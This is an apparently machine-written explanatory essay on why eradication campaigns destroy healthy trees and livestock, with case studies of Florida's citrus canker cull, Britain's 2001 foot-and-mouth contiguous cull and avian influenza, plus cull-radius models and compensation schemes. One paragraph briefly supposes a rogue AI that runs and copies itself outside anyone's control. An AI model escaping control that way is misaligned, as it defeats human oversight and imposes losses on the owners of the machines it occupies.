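# Public resistance to destroying healthy hosts in eradication campaigns, and what it implies for eradicating rogue AI

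## Why eradication campaigns destroy healthy trees and animals

An eradication campaign is an organised attempt to remove every instance of a disease or pest from a territory, so that the measures against it can end. Governments mount such campaigns against infections of crops and livestock, and their main method is often to find and kill the trees or animals that carry the infection. The alternative is endemic management, in which a government accepts that the infection will stay and tries to keep its damage tolerable. Eradication usually costs more per year while it lasts but little afterwards if it works, whereas spending on endemic management continues indefinitely.

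A host is whatever the infection lives in, which may be a tree, an animal or a whole flock. A healthy host is one that shows no sign of infection when officials order its destruction. A few healthy hosts do carry the infection, but nobody can tell which ones by looking. A bystander owner is someone who loses a healthy host to protect other people's trees or animals. There can be many bystander owners. Roughly three-quarters of the garden trees Florida felled to fight citrus canker, and four-fifths of the farms Britain emptied of livestock in 2001, had no confirmed infection.

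### Why killing only the visibly sick fails

Inspectors can't see cryptic infection, which can already spread but shows no symptoms. In warm, wet weather, the first marks of canker, a bacterial disease of citrus, appear four to seven days after the bacterium enters the plant, but in other weather they can take more than 60 days, according to Shahbaz, Ali and colleagues (2022), in *Citrus Canker Pathogen, Its Mechanism of Infection, Eradication, and Impacts*.

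Suppose each infected farm passes a disease to two others before its own animals look ill. If officials wait for symptoms and then slaughter at once, each farm they clear will already have infected two more, and the number of new cases will double with each round of infection. If they also slaughter enough neighbouring farms' animals to catch two-thirds of the newly infected farms before those farms pass the disease on, each case will cause only two-thirds of a new case on average, and the outbreak will die out. In general, if a host infects R others before it shows signs, and officials remove a fraction f of those others in time, the infection shrinks only when R × (1 − f) is less than 1.

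Pre-emptive culling, the destruction of hosts judged to be at risk without proof that they are infected, is a way of raising f. Officials cannot see which neighbours are infected, so they destroy all of them, or all of some class of them. Culling uninfected farms also leaves fewer susceptible farms around a case for the virus to spread to. Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009) stress this effect in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, their reanalysis of Britain's 2001 epidemic. British officials were trying to reach undetected infection, but killing uninfected herds also helped.

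How much the slaughter beyond infected farms helped is disputed. Modellers at the University of Warwick estimate that more than three times as many farms would have been affected if Britain had killed livestock on infected farms only. Some vets never accepted this kind of modelling. In *Lessons to be learned from foot and mouth outbreaks*, published in Vet Times, a group of vets backed rapid slaughter on infected farms, which had worked in Britain in 1967–68 and in Denmark in 1982. They were "vehemently opposed" to slaughter on neighbouring farms because the model behind it ignored which species each farm kept, and species differ widely in how much virus they give off and how much it takes to infect them.

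That is a fair complaint about the 2001 advice, but the later model of Tildesley and colleagues does distinguish cattle from sheep. In it, even a cull aimed at the lowest-risk neighbours left fewer farms empty on average (about 11,400) than no cull of neighbours (about 13,100). These figures come from simulations, and their ranges overlap. The same paper also cites an estimate that only a few per cent of the farms Britain culled pre-emptively may have been infected.

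### Citrus canker in Florida

Canker raises corky lesions on leaves, twigs and fruit, and in bad cases makes a tree shed its leaves and fruit early. It does not infect people, and the lesions do not reach the inside of the fruit. The damage is commercial, because buyers of fresh fruit reject blemished oranges and grapefruit, and canker-free states refuse shipments from states with the disease. Removing canker therefore benefits the growers and packers who sell fresh fruit, while a homeowner with one grapefruit tree can keep eating its fruit even if the tree is infected.

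Florida had declared canker eradicated twice before its best-known campaign began. The first outbreak came in 1910 on rootstock from Japan, according to the US National Research Council's *Strategic Planning for the Florida Citrus Industry* (2010). Officials destroyed more than three million nursery plants and over a quarter of a million field trees, and declared success in 1933. In 1984 they destroyed over twenty million more plants because of a milder strain, which bacteriologists later reclassified as a separate disease. Canker itself reappeared in 1986, in gardens around Tampa Bay and in nearby groves. For the first time, officials felled trees in private gardens and culled trees only because they stood near an infected one. The cull radius, the distance around a detected case within which every host is destroyed, was 125 feet (38 metres). The toll was small, at 600 residential trees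 and almost 90,000 commercial ones. The state declared canker eradicated in 1994, after two years without a detection.

A year later inspectors found it near Miami International Airport. It then turned up in west-central Florida, where the bacterium was genetically identical to the one from the 1980s. The National Research Council concludes from this match that the earlier eradication had failed. Officials always infer eradication from having looked and found nothing, and cryptic infection makes that inference shaky.

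Florida's campaign against citrus canker from 1995 to 2006 started with the old 125-foot radius. After a year of study, it switched to the 1,900-foot rule, which required the destruction of all citrus within 1,900 feet (579 metres) of an infected tree. The Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services' *Comprehensive Report on Citrus Canker in Florida* (2012) puts the total at 16,508,095 trees, of which 11.3 million stood in groves, 4.3 million in nurseries and 850,643 in gardens. Its county entries for gardens add up to 230,266 infected trees and 620,377 that were only "exposed", the department's word for healthy hosts inside the radius. In Miami-Dade, where the outbreak began, 38 per cent of the felled garden trees were infected, compared with 2 per cent in Orange County, around Orlando. At Palm Bay in 2002, four infected trees on two adjoining properties led to the felling of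 985 trees on 308 properties, and the survey of the surrounding area found no other infected trees.

The Los Angeles Times' *Homeowners lose round against Florida in citrus canker fight* describes many homeowners' anger that the state had destroyed their property to protect an industry. Lawsuits delayed the tree cutting for long stretches. In January 2006, after two seasons of hurricanes had spread the bacterium across the state, the US Department of Agriculture withdrew its funding and Florida switched to managing the disease as endemic.

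### Foot-and-mouth disease in Britain

Foot-and-mouth disease is a viral infection of cattle, sheep, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals. It causes fever and blisters and cuts milk and growth, but it kills few adult animals and rarely infects people. Governments fight it because of trade, since a country with the disease loses much of its export market for meat and livestock until it can show that it is free again. Farmers who export therefore have the most to gain from eradication, but the costs of Britain's 2001 campaign fell much more widely. *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, estimates that farming, the food chain and their suppliers bore net costs of £0.6 billion. Tourism and related trades lost between £4.5 billion and £5.4 billion in revenue, by the same estimate, as footpaths closed and pictures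 of burning carcasses appeared around the world.

Vets confirmed foot-and-mouth disease in Britain on 20 February 2001, by which time at least 57 farms already had it. Sheep, in which the signs are particularly hard to see, had done most of the spreading. The government began with stamping out, the veterinary policy of killing all susceptible animals on infected premises, but its scientific advisers warned in March that officials were lagging behind the disease and that cases could grow exponentially. Officials then added two kinds of pre-emptive cull. One killed sheep within three kilometres of infected farms in north Cumbria and south-west Scotland. The other, the contiguous cull, killed susceptible livestock on farms bordering an infected one and officially began on 27 March.

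Tildesley and colleagues count 2,026 infected farms, 250 suspected ones and 8,570 that officials culled pre-emptively, so only 18.6 per cent of the farms culled for disease control were confirmed cases. The disease-control culls killed more than four million animals. Over two million others were slaughtered on welfare grounds because bans on moving livestock had stranded them. Farmers put up considerable resistance to the contiguous cull, and officials never carried it out in full. From 26 April, officials exempted some cattle and rare breeds. The last case came on 30 September 2001, and in January 2002 Britain returned to the international list of countries free of the disease.

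### Avian influenza in poultry

Of the three diseases, only avian influenza is a real danger to people. The strains now circulating descend from a virus first identified in China in 1996, and between 2005 and 2024 they led to the death or slaughter of over 633 million poultry, according to the World Organisation for Animal Health's *HPAI report 77* (2025). The report also lists more than 2,500 human infections with various bird flu subtypes. US health authorities rate the current risk to the public as low, but officials fear that the virus could change into one that causes a pandemic. Poultry exporters have a more immediate worry, which is losing foreign markets. When Georgia, the largest producer of meat chickens in the United States, found an infected commercial flock in January 2026, Mexico suspended imports of the state's poultry and eggs, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's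 *Bird flu detected in another Georgia poultry facility, third case this month* (2026).

When bird flu reaches a farm, officials kill every bird on the site, even if only one has tested positive, under a policy called stamping out. At large egg farms, that can be more than a million birds (TRT World, *Avian flu outbreak kills more than 50M birds in US*). At a breeding farm in Portugal in the autumn of 2026, the virus killed about 300 of 61,000 chickens before officials culled the rest (BolNews, *UK Poultry Hit Hard by H5N1 Avian Flu Outbreaks*, 2026). Neighbours, however, keep their birds. In Georgia, officials restrict poultry movement and step up testing within ten kilometres of an infected site, but kill a neighbouring flock only if it tests positive. Nearly all the healthy birds that die therefore belong to someone whose flock has the disease.

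US poultry losses to bird flu since early 2022 had passed 206 million birds by the end of March 2026, when officials destroyed the 1,000th commercial flock, according to The Cattle Site's *Bird flu surges in US poultry as wild migration spreads virus*. *Okeechobee egg facility tests positive for bird flu* (Kelley, 2026) reports that an outbreak at a Florida egg farm in November 2026 condemned about 1.7 million more. Wild birds keep bringing the virus back. The US Department of Agriculture traced about 30 per cent of cases directly to wild birds in 2015 and 85 per cent in 2022. University of Minnesota researchers now think the virus is probably endemic, and turkey growers in that state are asking for vaccines, according to CBS News' *Bird flu hits more than 200,000 birds*. Slaughter still clears the virus from individual farms, but it seems unlikely to eliminate it from the whole country.

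### Three outcomes, and a claim to test

The public costs below are not strictly comparable. The Florida figures are for single years. The American bird flu figure, from Food Safety News' *Avian flu outbreaks in U.S. take more than 22.8 million birds* (2022), is the federal cost of the earlier 2014–15 outbreak.

| | Citrus canker, Florida | Foot-and-mouth disease, Britain | Avian influenza, United States |
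|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1995–2006 | February–September 2001 | Since early 2022 |
| Rule applied | All citrus within 125 feet of an infected tree, later within 1,900 feet | All susceptible animals on infected farms; from late March also on bordering farms, and sheep within 3 km in some areas | Every bird on an infected site; testing and movement limits around it |
| Hosts destroyed | 16.5 million trees | Over 4 million animals on about 10,800 farms, plus over 2 million for welfare reasons | Over 206 million birds by March 2026, including those the virus killed |
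| Share with no confirmed infection | 73% of garden trees; no split for groves and nurseries | 81% of farms | Close to none by flock; probably high by bird |
| Public cost | $10 million in 1996, $145 million in 2000 | Over £3 billion | $1 billion in 2014–15 |
| Outcome | Abandoned for endemic management | Eradicated | Continuing |
| Main sources | Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services; National Research Council | National Audit Office; Tildesley and colleagues | The Cattle Site; Food Safety News |

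Florida's experience suggests the general claim that the losses a campaign imposes on bystander owners force governments to abandon eradication and manage the disease as endemic. On this account, officials destroy many healthy hosts, and the owners sue, lobby or refuse entry. This slows the work, the infection spreads in the meantime, and the government eventually gives up.

The other two campaigns give reason to doubt that public resistance makes eradication fail. Britain destroyed a larger share of healthy hosts than Florida did and also met resistance, but it eradicated the disease in seven months. Bird flu may be becoming permanent in the United States although few owners of healthy flocks have lost anything. The failure against canker also has rival explanations, especially the hurricanes, and Shahbaz and colleagues attribute the end of both Florida's and Brazil's programmes to the expense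 of eradication in places that the disease kept re-entering. A weaker claim may still be right, that resistance delays eradication and the delay makes only some campaigns fail.

The claim also bears on rogue AI, meaning an AI system that runs, and may copy itself, outside anyone's control. Its hosts would be computers, and a government trying to remove every copy might have to disable machines that show no sign of it. If bystander losses do force eradication campaigns to retreat, a plan to eradicate a rogue AI would have to deal with the owners of those machines as well as the software.

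## How the area of destruction is chosen

Once officials decide to kill hosts around a detected case, they have to choose a radius, which largely determines how many bystander owners are affected. Area grows with the square of the radius, so doubling the radius means destroying about four times as many trees. If the radius is too short, trees just outside the circle may already carry the infection and restart the outbreak.

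### A model of the best radius

Cunniffe, Stutt and colleagues (2015), in *Optimising and Communicating Options for the Control of Invasive Plant Disease*, looked for the radius of destruction that minimises the total number of trees lost. They adapted earlier models fitted to the spread of canker through gardens in Miami. One of the earlier papers, *Optimal strategies for the eradication of asiatic citrus canker* (2009), had already found an optimum for places where the trees are unevenly distributed.

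The model of Cunniffe and colleagues starts with 2,000 trees at random positions in a square two kilometres on a side. That is five trees per hectare, a plausible density for citrus in Florida's gardens. Every tree is in one of five states:

- Susceptible: the tree has no infection.
- Exposed: the tree has the infection but cannot yet pass it on. This lasts ten days on average. (Florida's officials used the same word for any healthy-looking tree inside the cull radius.)
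- Cryptic: the tree can infect others but shows no symptoms. This lasts 100 days on average.
- Infected: the tree has visible symptoms and can infect others.
- Removed: crews have felled the tree.

A healthy tree *i* catches the infection at the rate

φᵢ = ω × (ε + β × Σⱼ K(dᵢⱼ))

where the sum runs over every tree *j* that can currently infect others, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two trees. K is the dispersal kernel, which gives how the chance of infection falls with distance, and β sets the overall speed of spread. The term ω lowers the rate in unsuitable weather, and ε adds infection arriving from outside the square. By default the modellers keep the weather suitable throughout (ω = 1) and let nothing in from outside (ε = 0). The risk to a tree is then just the sum of the risks from all the infectious trees around it, with nearer trees counting for more.

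The default kernel is exponential, K(d) = A × exp(−d/α), with α set to 20 metres. A tree 20 metres from an infectious one faces 37 per cent of the risk to a tree right beside the infectious one, and a tree 100 metres away faces 0.7 per cent. The constant A scales the kernel so that β is the number of trees an average infectious tree infects per day while all its neighbours are healthy. With β at 0.03, a tree infects about three others during its 100 cryptic days and continues to infect others until someone fells it.

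Inspectors in the model visit every tree every 90 days and spot 80 per cent of those with symptoms. After a 60-day notice period, crews cut down each detected tree and every other tree within a radius L of it. Each run begins with two exposed trees and ends when no infection remains. The modellers count a tree as lost if it catches the disease or is cut down.

Cunniffe and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated epidemics, trying radii from zero to 500 metres. At a radius of zero, where crews felled only the trees inspectors had found infected, the median loss was 1,980 of the 2,000 trees. As the radius grew, crews caught more of the infected trees that did not yet show symptoms, and the median loss fell to 132 trees, or 6.6 per cent, at 159 metres. Beyond that radius, crews caught little more infection and felled more healthy trees, so the loss rose again.

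The best radius is eight times the kernel's 20-metre scale because, by the time crews arrive, some newly infected trees have already infected others further out. If trees stood evenly, the formula would put about 89 per cent of a tree's direct infections within 75 metres of it and 99.7 per cent within 159 metres. At a radius of 75 metres, the outcome depends heavily on luck. One run ended after 790 days with fewer than a tenth of the trees lost, while another with identical settings lasted 4,300 days, with almost nine-tenths lost. The median epidemic lasts longest, about 3,200 days, at a radius of 63 metres, because crews remove enough trees to slow the disease but too few to stop it.

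Officials who care more about avoiding a bad outcome than about the average result would choose a larger circle. At 159 metres, one run in twenty loses more than 309 trees. At 194 metres the median loss is a little higher, at 149 trees, but one run in twenty loses more than 271. Any radius between 122 and 329 metres keeps the chance of losing more than a fifth of the trees below 10 per cent, and Cunniffe and colleagues suggest about 225 metres, near the middle of that range. Losses rise much more steeply below the best radius than above it, so officials who are unsure of the right distance should choose a larger one.

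The table gives the area of a single circle under each rule and the number of trees inside it at the model's density.

| Radius | Area | Trees at 5 per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| 125 feet (38 m), Florida's earlier rule | 0.46 hectares (1.1 acres) | 2 |
| 159 m, lowest median loss | 7.9 hectares (20 acres) | 40 |
| 225 m, the modellers' cautious choice | 15.9 hectares (39 acres) | 80 |
| 1,900 feet (579 m), Florida's later rule | 105 hectares (260 acres) | 527 |

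Increasing the radius from 125 to 1,900 feet multiplied the area by 231. A single 1,900-foot circle would cover more than a quarter of the model's square, and clearing it would destroy four times as many trees as are lost in the median epidemic at the optimal radius. Real neighbourhoods could also have more trees per hectare than the model. The 985 trees that Florida felled around two adjoining properties at Palm Bay stood in roughly one such circle, at a density of about nine per hectare.

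Florida's radius was not necessarily more than three times too long. Cunniffe and colleagues modelled a slower, more local spread than earlier researchers had estimated for Miami (α = 37 metres, β = 0.036) so that they could test harder conditions, such as longer cryptic periods or longer delays before felling, without the best policy becoming to fell every tree in the small square at once. When they repeated the exercise with the Miami values, keeping the chance of losing more than half the trees below 10 per cent required a radius between 287 and 549 metres. Florida's 579 metres lies just above that range. The best radius also grows when the modellers give weight to the risk of canker escaping from the square, and when there are legal delays or trees that inspectors cannot reach, both of which were common in Florida.

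Someone defending the homeowners could instead question what the model counts as a loss. It counts an infected tree as lost, just like a healthy tree that crews fell. That is roughly right for a grower who sells fresh fruit, but a homeowner loses an infected tree only when the state cuts it down. If the model counted only felled trees as losses in gardens, and infected ones were left standing, the best radius for homeowners would be zero, with no trees felled. The optimum of 159 metres therefore depends on the assumption that canker is worth eradicating, which many owners of garden trees did not accept.

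### How Florida arrived at 1,900 feet

Florida based its earlier radius of 125 feet on work in Argentina, where researchers had detected wind-blown canker bacteria up to 32 metres (105 feet) from infected trees. *Citrus canker* (Gottwald, Graham and Schubert, 2002) describes how that rule failed and what replaced it. Tim Gottwald was a plant pathologist at the US Department of Agriculture and Tim Schubert worked for Florida's agriculture department, so both knew the programme from the inside.

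Even before the Miami outbreak, there were signs that canker could travel much further than 32 metres. In August 1989 a rainstorm carried it from three lemon trees at a rural house into a new orange grove next door, where it started four patches of disease 230 to 810 metres away. In January 1996 a storm with tornadoes crossed the infected part of Miami. By midsummer canker had moved six or seven miles to the north-east, and the infected area had grown from about 14 square miles to 86.

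The Asian citrus leafminer, an insect that reached Florida in 1993, had also made infection easier. It tunnels under the surface of young leaves. An ordinary wound on a citrus leaf heals in a day or two, but the leafminer's tunnels stay open for 10 to 14 days, and infecting a leaf through them takes between a hundredth and a thousandth of the usual dose of bacteria. Small numbers of bacteria carried far by the wind, which would once have landed harmlessly, could now start new infections. Gottwald and Irey (2007), in *Post-hurricane analysis of citrus canker II*, name the leafminer as one of the main biological reasons for the longer radius.

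The eradication programme doubted that measurements from Argentine orchards applied to Florida's weather or to city gardens, and in August 1998 it asked for a new study. Gottwald's team studied five areas of urban Miami and published the results as *Geo-referenced spatiotemporal analysis of the urban citrus canker epidemic in Florida* (2002). They mapped 18,769 garden trees by satellite positioning and used the age of the lesions to estimate when each diseased tree was infected. For each 30-day period, they measured the distance from each newly diseased tree to the nearest one that already had the disease. The greatest distance in a period ranged from 12 to 3,474 metres. Symptoms were easiest to see 107 days after a storm with wind and rain.

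A group of scientists, regulators and citrus producers then looked at the preliminary results and chose 1,900 feet as the distance that would include most of the new infections arising from one diseased tree within 30 days. The account does not include homeowners among those who made the choice, or the number of healthy trees the group was willing to fell for each infected tree it caught. Cunniffe and colleagues later tried to balance the loss of healthy trees against the removal of infected ones.

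Later descriptions make the choice look more exact than it was. EPPO's *Scientific and practical aspects of the eradication programme against Xanthomonas axonopodis* (2001), a summary by a European plant-health body, reports that research showed the distance "had to be increased to 580 m". Parliament of Australia's *Note on Florida's citrus* (2004) gives 1,902 feet as the average distance that canker spread in 30 days. Gottwald and Irey describe the aim as removing 95 to 99 per cent of the exposed trees and of those infected without visible symptoms. These accounts conflict, because a radius equal to the average distance would leave many infections outside the circle, while one that caught 99 per cent would leave hardly any. The field study supports the modest claim that canker often travelled well beyond 125 feet. Choosing exactly 1,900 feet was a judgement about how much of the remaining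 risk to accept.

The measurements have weaknesses that could make the radius either too long or too short. Gottwald's team call the nearest-tree distance conservative, since the real source of an infection may have been a tree further away. That is true if the survey found every earlier infection and people did not carry the bacterium. If the survey missed an infected tree close by, or a gardener brought the disease on shears, the method would record a long airborne spread that never happened. A radius based on the 30-day window, however, looks too short. Canker could spread for over three months before inspectors were likely to see it, and for longer before crews arrived, so some of it would already have spread beyond that radius.

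Rare, long jumps are a larger source of uncertainty. Cunniffe and colleagues report that other researchers fitted two kernels to the Miami data, an exponential curve and a Cauchy curve, K(d) = A/(1 + (d/α)²), and found that they matched it almost equally well. The Cauchy curve falls much more slowly at long range. If α is 37 metres in both, the risk at 1,900 feet is about one six-millionth of the risk right beside the infected tree under the exponential curve, but about 1/250 of it under the Cauchy curve. If the exponential curve is right, the destruction in the outer part of Florida's circle was almost all waste. If the Cauchy curve is right, infection could keep appearing beyond any circle that the state might plausibly draw. The data could not show which was right, because canker was also entering the study areas from outside, and these new arrivals produce a pattern much like that of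 a long-tailed kernel.

The distinction affects whether culling can work at all. In Cunniffe and colleagues' model, a 100-metre radius can still control a slow infection with the Cauchy kernel. If β rises from 0.007 to 0.01 per day, the best radius rises to about 300 metres, and the chance of losing more than a fifth of the trees is at least 10 per cent whatever the radius.

According to the National Research Council, homeowners opposed felling uninfected trees without evidence that those trees could spread the disease. Their lawsuits led to a moratorium in 1998, during which Florida developed the new 1,900-foot radius. The field study did not provide the evidence they wanted, because it could support the claim that some trees within 1,900 feet of an infected one were probably infected too, but could not show that any particular tree was. The density of infection also varied so much between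 places such as Miami-Dade and Orange County that a uniform radius suited some neighbourhoods badly.

Some scientists questioned whether canker deserved such a campaign. Dean Gabriel of the University of Florida told the business magazine Florida Trend that, without quarantine laws, canker "wouldn't greatly affect the marketability of the fruit". According to the magazine, Gottwald himself had called the disease devastating mainly for its "socioeconomic and political impact". This objection matters to the choice of radius even if the distance estimates are right, because the case for felling 500 trees to catch a few infected ones depends on how much harm the infected ones would do.

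Brazil responded differently to the same insect. In the state of São Paulo, patches of canker rose from 25 in 1995 to 4,180 in 1999 after the leafminer spread. In lightly infected groves, officials continued to destroy only the trees within 30 metres of a diseased one. From July 1999 they destroyed the whole grove if more than 0.5 per cent of its trees had the disease. The area destroyed therefore grew with the amount of infection that inspectors found, and most of the extra loss fell on the owner of the infected grove. This rule suits commercial groves, where one owner has thousands of trees. On a Miami street, each garden may have only one or two, so destroying more than the infected tree soon means destroying a neighbour's.

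### The dispute over Britain's contiguous cull

Britain in 2001 used a farm's boundary where Florida used a circle, for much the same reason. Mathematical modellers, including Matt Keeling, worked on the epidemic while it was going on. Their models treated each farm as a single host and estimated the chance that one farm would infect another. In the version that Tildesley and colleagues later used, which adapts Keeling's model and has Keeling as a co-author, the rate at which farm *i* infects farm *j* has three parts:

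rate = (transmissibility of *i*) × (susceptibility of *j*) × K(distance between them)

A farm's transmissibility and susceptibility depend on how many cattle and sheep it keeps. The researchers estimated the kernel K from contacts that investigators had traced, and estimated the parameters separately for Cumbria, Devon, the rest of England, Wales and Scotland.

Vets who opposed the cull wanted people with local knowledge to judge each farm. Britain already had a category, "dangerous contacts", for farms that a vet judged at risk because their animals had been near infected ones or had been exposed to the virus in some other way, such as through a visiting vehicle. The practical question was whether killing livestock on infected farms and dangerous contacts would have been enough, without automatically killing neighbours' animals. The debate continued for years after the epidemic. In *Nature*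 in 2007, three veterinary researchers, R. P. Kitching, N. M. Taylor and M. V. Thrusfield, challenged work on vaccination by the same group of modellers, who replied in the same issue.

Tildesley and colleagues tested this by simulating the 2001 epidemic under five policies for neighbouring farms: culling none of them, a random selection, those at lowest risk, those at highest risk, or all of them. Every policy also culls infected farms and dangerous contacts. The three selective policies cull between 70 and 90 per cent of neighbours, depending on the region, in line with the estimated pattern of 2001. The researchers also simulated a ring cull, which takes every farm within a fixed radius of an infected one. The figures below are averages and include both infected farms and those culled pre-emptively. In the real epidemic, the total was 10,598 farms over 220 days.

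| Policy towards neighbouring farms | Farms emptied, 2001 epidemic | Duration in days | Farms emptied, outbreak starting in Cumbria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cull none | 13,145 | 346 | 9,207 |
| Cull the lowest-risk | 11,405 | 234 | 7,068 |
| Cull at random | 10,413 | 208 | 6,018 |
| Cull the highest-risk | 9,287 | 191 | 5,561 |
| Cull all | 9,223 | 195 | 5,514 |
| Ring cull at the best radius | 11,125 (0.8 km) | 137 | 4,801 (2 km) |

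The Cumbrian figures assume faster culling than Britain managed in 2001, so they are comparable with one another but not with the other columns.

Culling every neighbour empties about 3,900 fewer farms than culling none. Culling only those at highest risk does almost as well, and with more luck in the choice of farms some owners would have escaped the cull. Tildesley and colleagues found that Britain chose badly. Officials concentrated on sheep and small farms, although infected farms tended to keep cattle and cattle numbers were a major risk factor. The researchers estimate that this emptied 1,000 to 2,000 extra farms and prolonged the epidemic by up to a month. The modellers who analysed the epidemic in 2001 had not considered that officials might be targeting the wrong farms. To that extent the vets were right that the choice of farms mattered. In the simulations, a contiguous cull still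 does better than having none, even when officials choose poorly.

The researchers also looked at how far tracing could replace culling neighbours. If officials in Cumbria culled no dangerous contacts, the best policy was to cull more than five neighbours for each infected farm. If they culled five dangerous contacts per infected farm, which would have been far more successful than their tracing in 2001, the best policy still included about three neighbours. A vet could reasonably object that the model leaves out veterinary judgement. It picks dangerous contacts at random, using a formula with the same distance kernel as the infection. A real inspector might know that two neighbouring farms share a milk lorry or that a river separates them, and could do better or worse than the formula.

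The best policy also depends on the kernel, which the researchers varied in height (how infectious the virus is overall) and width (how far it travels). When the height is low, each infected farm passes the virus to few others, and the best policy is to cull only infected farms and dangerous contacts. Above a critical height, the best policy switches to culling every neighbour, which saves up to about 14,000 farms. A wider kernel makes neighbour culling more valuable at moderate heights but less valuable at great heights, because the virus then jumps past the neighbours to farms that no boundary rule would reach.

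The effect of culling neighbouring farms also depends on local livestock density. For an outbreak that starts in Devon, culling a random selection of neighbours cuts the average number of farms emptied from 1,029 to 469. In Norfolk the same policy raises it from 28 to 29, and in Gwent, in south-east Wales, from 123 to 139. A single national rule was therefore bound to destroy some farms' livestock unnecessarily, but the extra losses in low-risk counties were small compared with the reductions in places like Devon and Cumbria. Cunniffe and colleagues found the same imbalance for citrus, where culling too little does much more harm than culling too much.

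The vets' strongest argument is that no one can observe how the epidemic would have gone without the contiguous cull. Both the no-cull figure and the claimed saving come from simulations fitted to data from an epidemic in which officials were culling neighbours for most of the time. In the table, the ring cull ends the 2001 epidemic 58 days sooner than culling all neighbours but empties about 1,900 more farms. Modelling can't decide for a government which outcome is better. A tourist business would probably prefer the shorter epidemic, and a farmer inside the ring would not.

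### Why bird flu orders take whole flocks

Orders against avian influenza usually cover every bird on the infected site and stop at its edge. Within a poultry shed, the risk of infection would fall little with distance, because tens of thousands of birds share the same air, litter and drinking lines. A bird at the far end is at risk within days, so there is no safe distance at which to stop. Testing every bird would be slow, and a negative result could be out of date by the time the laboratory returned it. The risk to workers is another reason not to wait. Officials usually extend the order to every shed on the site because people and equipment that move between sheds can carry the virus.

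Neighbours can keep their birds because the infection doesn't stay hidden for long. Chickens with the highly pathogenic strains often sicken and die within days, and a laboratory can quickly test samples from a neighbour's flock. Canker, by contrast, can stay hidden in a tree for months. The policy still kills healthy birds in the infected flock. At the Portuguese breeding farm, officials culled about 200 chickens for each one that the virus had killed. Some of those 200 would have caught the virus anyway, but nobody can count how many.

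### Picking hosts by the risk they pose

Felling every tree within a circle around a detected case ignores other things officials may know about the risk each tree poses. A tree in a crowded street can infect more neighbours than one standing alone, even if both are the same distance from the case. In *Risk‐based management of invading plant disease*, Hyatt‐Twynam, Parnell and colleagues (2017) tested whether fewer trees would be lost if crews felled those most likely to spread canker. They simulated epidemics on a map of a real neighbourhood north of Miami, which covered about one square kilometre and had 1,111 citrus trees. Each epidemic began with ten infected trees chosen at random. The simulations assumed that inspectors surveyed every 90 days and found all visible symptoms, and that crews felled trees immediately.

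After each survey, the computer gives every apparently healthy tree *i* a score

Eᵢ = qᵢ × Rᵢ^γ

where qᵢ is the estimated probability that the tree already has the infection. Rᵢ is the number of further trees it would be expected to infect if it did, given the trees still standing around it. The exponent γ sets how much weight to give to onward spread compared with the chance of infection. The procedure then has four steps:

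1. Crews fell every tree with visible symptoms.
2. The computer finds the remaining tree with the highest score.
3. If the score is above a set threshold, crews fell that tree.
4. The computer recalculates the scores, since each felled tree leaves the others with fewer trees to infect, and returns to step 2 until no score exceeds the threshold.

With the best settings, this method lost 326 trees on average, 24 per cent fewer than the 428 lost with the best fixed radius. The reduction was 35 per cent in a simulated orchard, but only 14 per cent on the Miami map with an exponential kernel, because infection then spreads in a fairly neat wave and distance alone is a good guide to risk.

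The best value of γ was 8.2, which puts great weight on onward spread. Crews often felled trees that were unlikely to be infected but had many neighbours. On average they felled about 175 trees, 16 per cent of the total, at the first survey. The disease also lasted longer, 4.55 years on average compared with 2.48 for the fixed radius. A campaign that depends on residents' patience, or whose export markets stay closed until the disease has gone, might prefer the fixed radius despite losing the extra hundred trees.

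The best fixed radius in these simulations was only 31 metres, shorter than the 125 feet (38 metres) that Florida had abandoned as too short. This is little support for the old rule, because Hyatt-Twynam and colleagues assumed perfect detection and instant felling, and gave no weight to canker escaping from the neighbourhood. Even under these assumptions, 38 per cent of the trees were lost with the best radius. Cunniffe and colleagues used much the same model of the same disease and got 159 metres, which shows how far an "optimal" radius depends on what modellers assume about inspectors and crews.

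A risk score would also be hard to explain to an owner. Anyone with a map can check whether a tree stands within 1,900 feet of a diseased one. Under the risk-based method, the decision to fell a tree depends on a calculation that uses the whole history of infection and felling nearby, and a healthy tree might be felled while one closer to the disease was spared. To meet this objection, Hyatt-Twynam and colleagues devised a simpler version in which every tree has its own cull radius, larger for trees in crowded places. Officials could publish these radii before any outbreak. This version lost 386 trees on average, 10 per cent fewer than the best single radius for all trees.

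To use either method, officials would need a map of every host and estimates of the speed and range of spread, including the shape of the kernel at long distances. They would also need to know how long infection stays hidden and how often inspectors miss it. Researchers had these estimates for Miami only because they had recorded canker spreading uncontrolled through the five study areas. When Hyatt-Twynam and colleagues gave the computer wrong values, the advantage of risk-based felling shrank as the error grew. With a moderate error, risk-based felling lost more trees than the variable radius, and with a severe one it did worse than the plain circle.

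## What owners lose and what they are paid

When officials destroy a healthy tree or animal, the owner loses its market value, the price a buyer would have paid for it just beforehand. Often the owner also loses income, because a replanted grove takes years to bear fruit and a livestock farmer may wait months before officials allow new animals onto the farm. Some owners lose something that has no price, such as a tree their parents planted, a breeding line built up over decades or a pet. Compensation schemes nearly always pay for market value in some form, but few pay for lost income, and the schemes in Florida, Britain and North America did not pay for owners' attachment to what they lost.

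### Gift cards for homeowners, acreage payments for growers

Florida's law, *Citrus canker eradication; compensation to homeowners whose trees have been removed* (Florida Statutes, 2001), offered homeowners a flat $100 a tree, provided that the legislature had appropriated the money, and left them free to seek more in court. By 2005 an owner received a $100 Walmart voucher for the first tree and a $55 cheque for each further one, according to *Millions still due in citrus removal* (Long, 2005).

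Even these sums arrived late. The federal government paid for most of the vouchers and in 2005 refused a request for more. The state's money for cheques ran out early because the 2004 hurricanes had spread canker, so crews were felling trees in many more gardens. By December 2005, homeowners had received about $39 million, 46,000 people were still waiting for payment, and the agriculture department was asking the legislature for another $17 million.

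A federal scheme compensated commercial growers for both market value and lost income. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *Funds for the replacement of commercial citrus trees*, gives $26 for each tree, up to a limit per acre of between $2,704 for grapefruit and $4,004 for limes. A companion rule, *Payments for the recovery of lost production income*, adds between $1,989 an acre for tangelos and $6,503 for limes. The owner of an acre of Valencia oranges could therefore receive $9,644. That is about $78 a tree at 123 trees per acre, the density at which the limit on replacement money takes effect.

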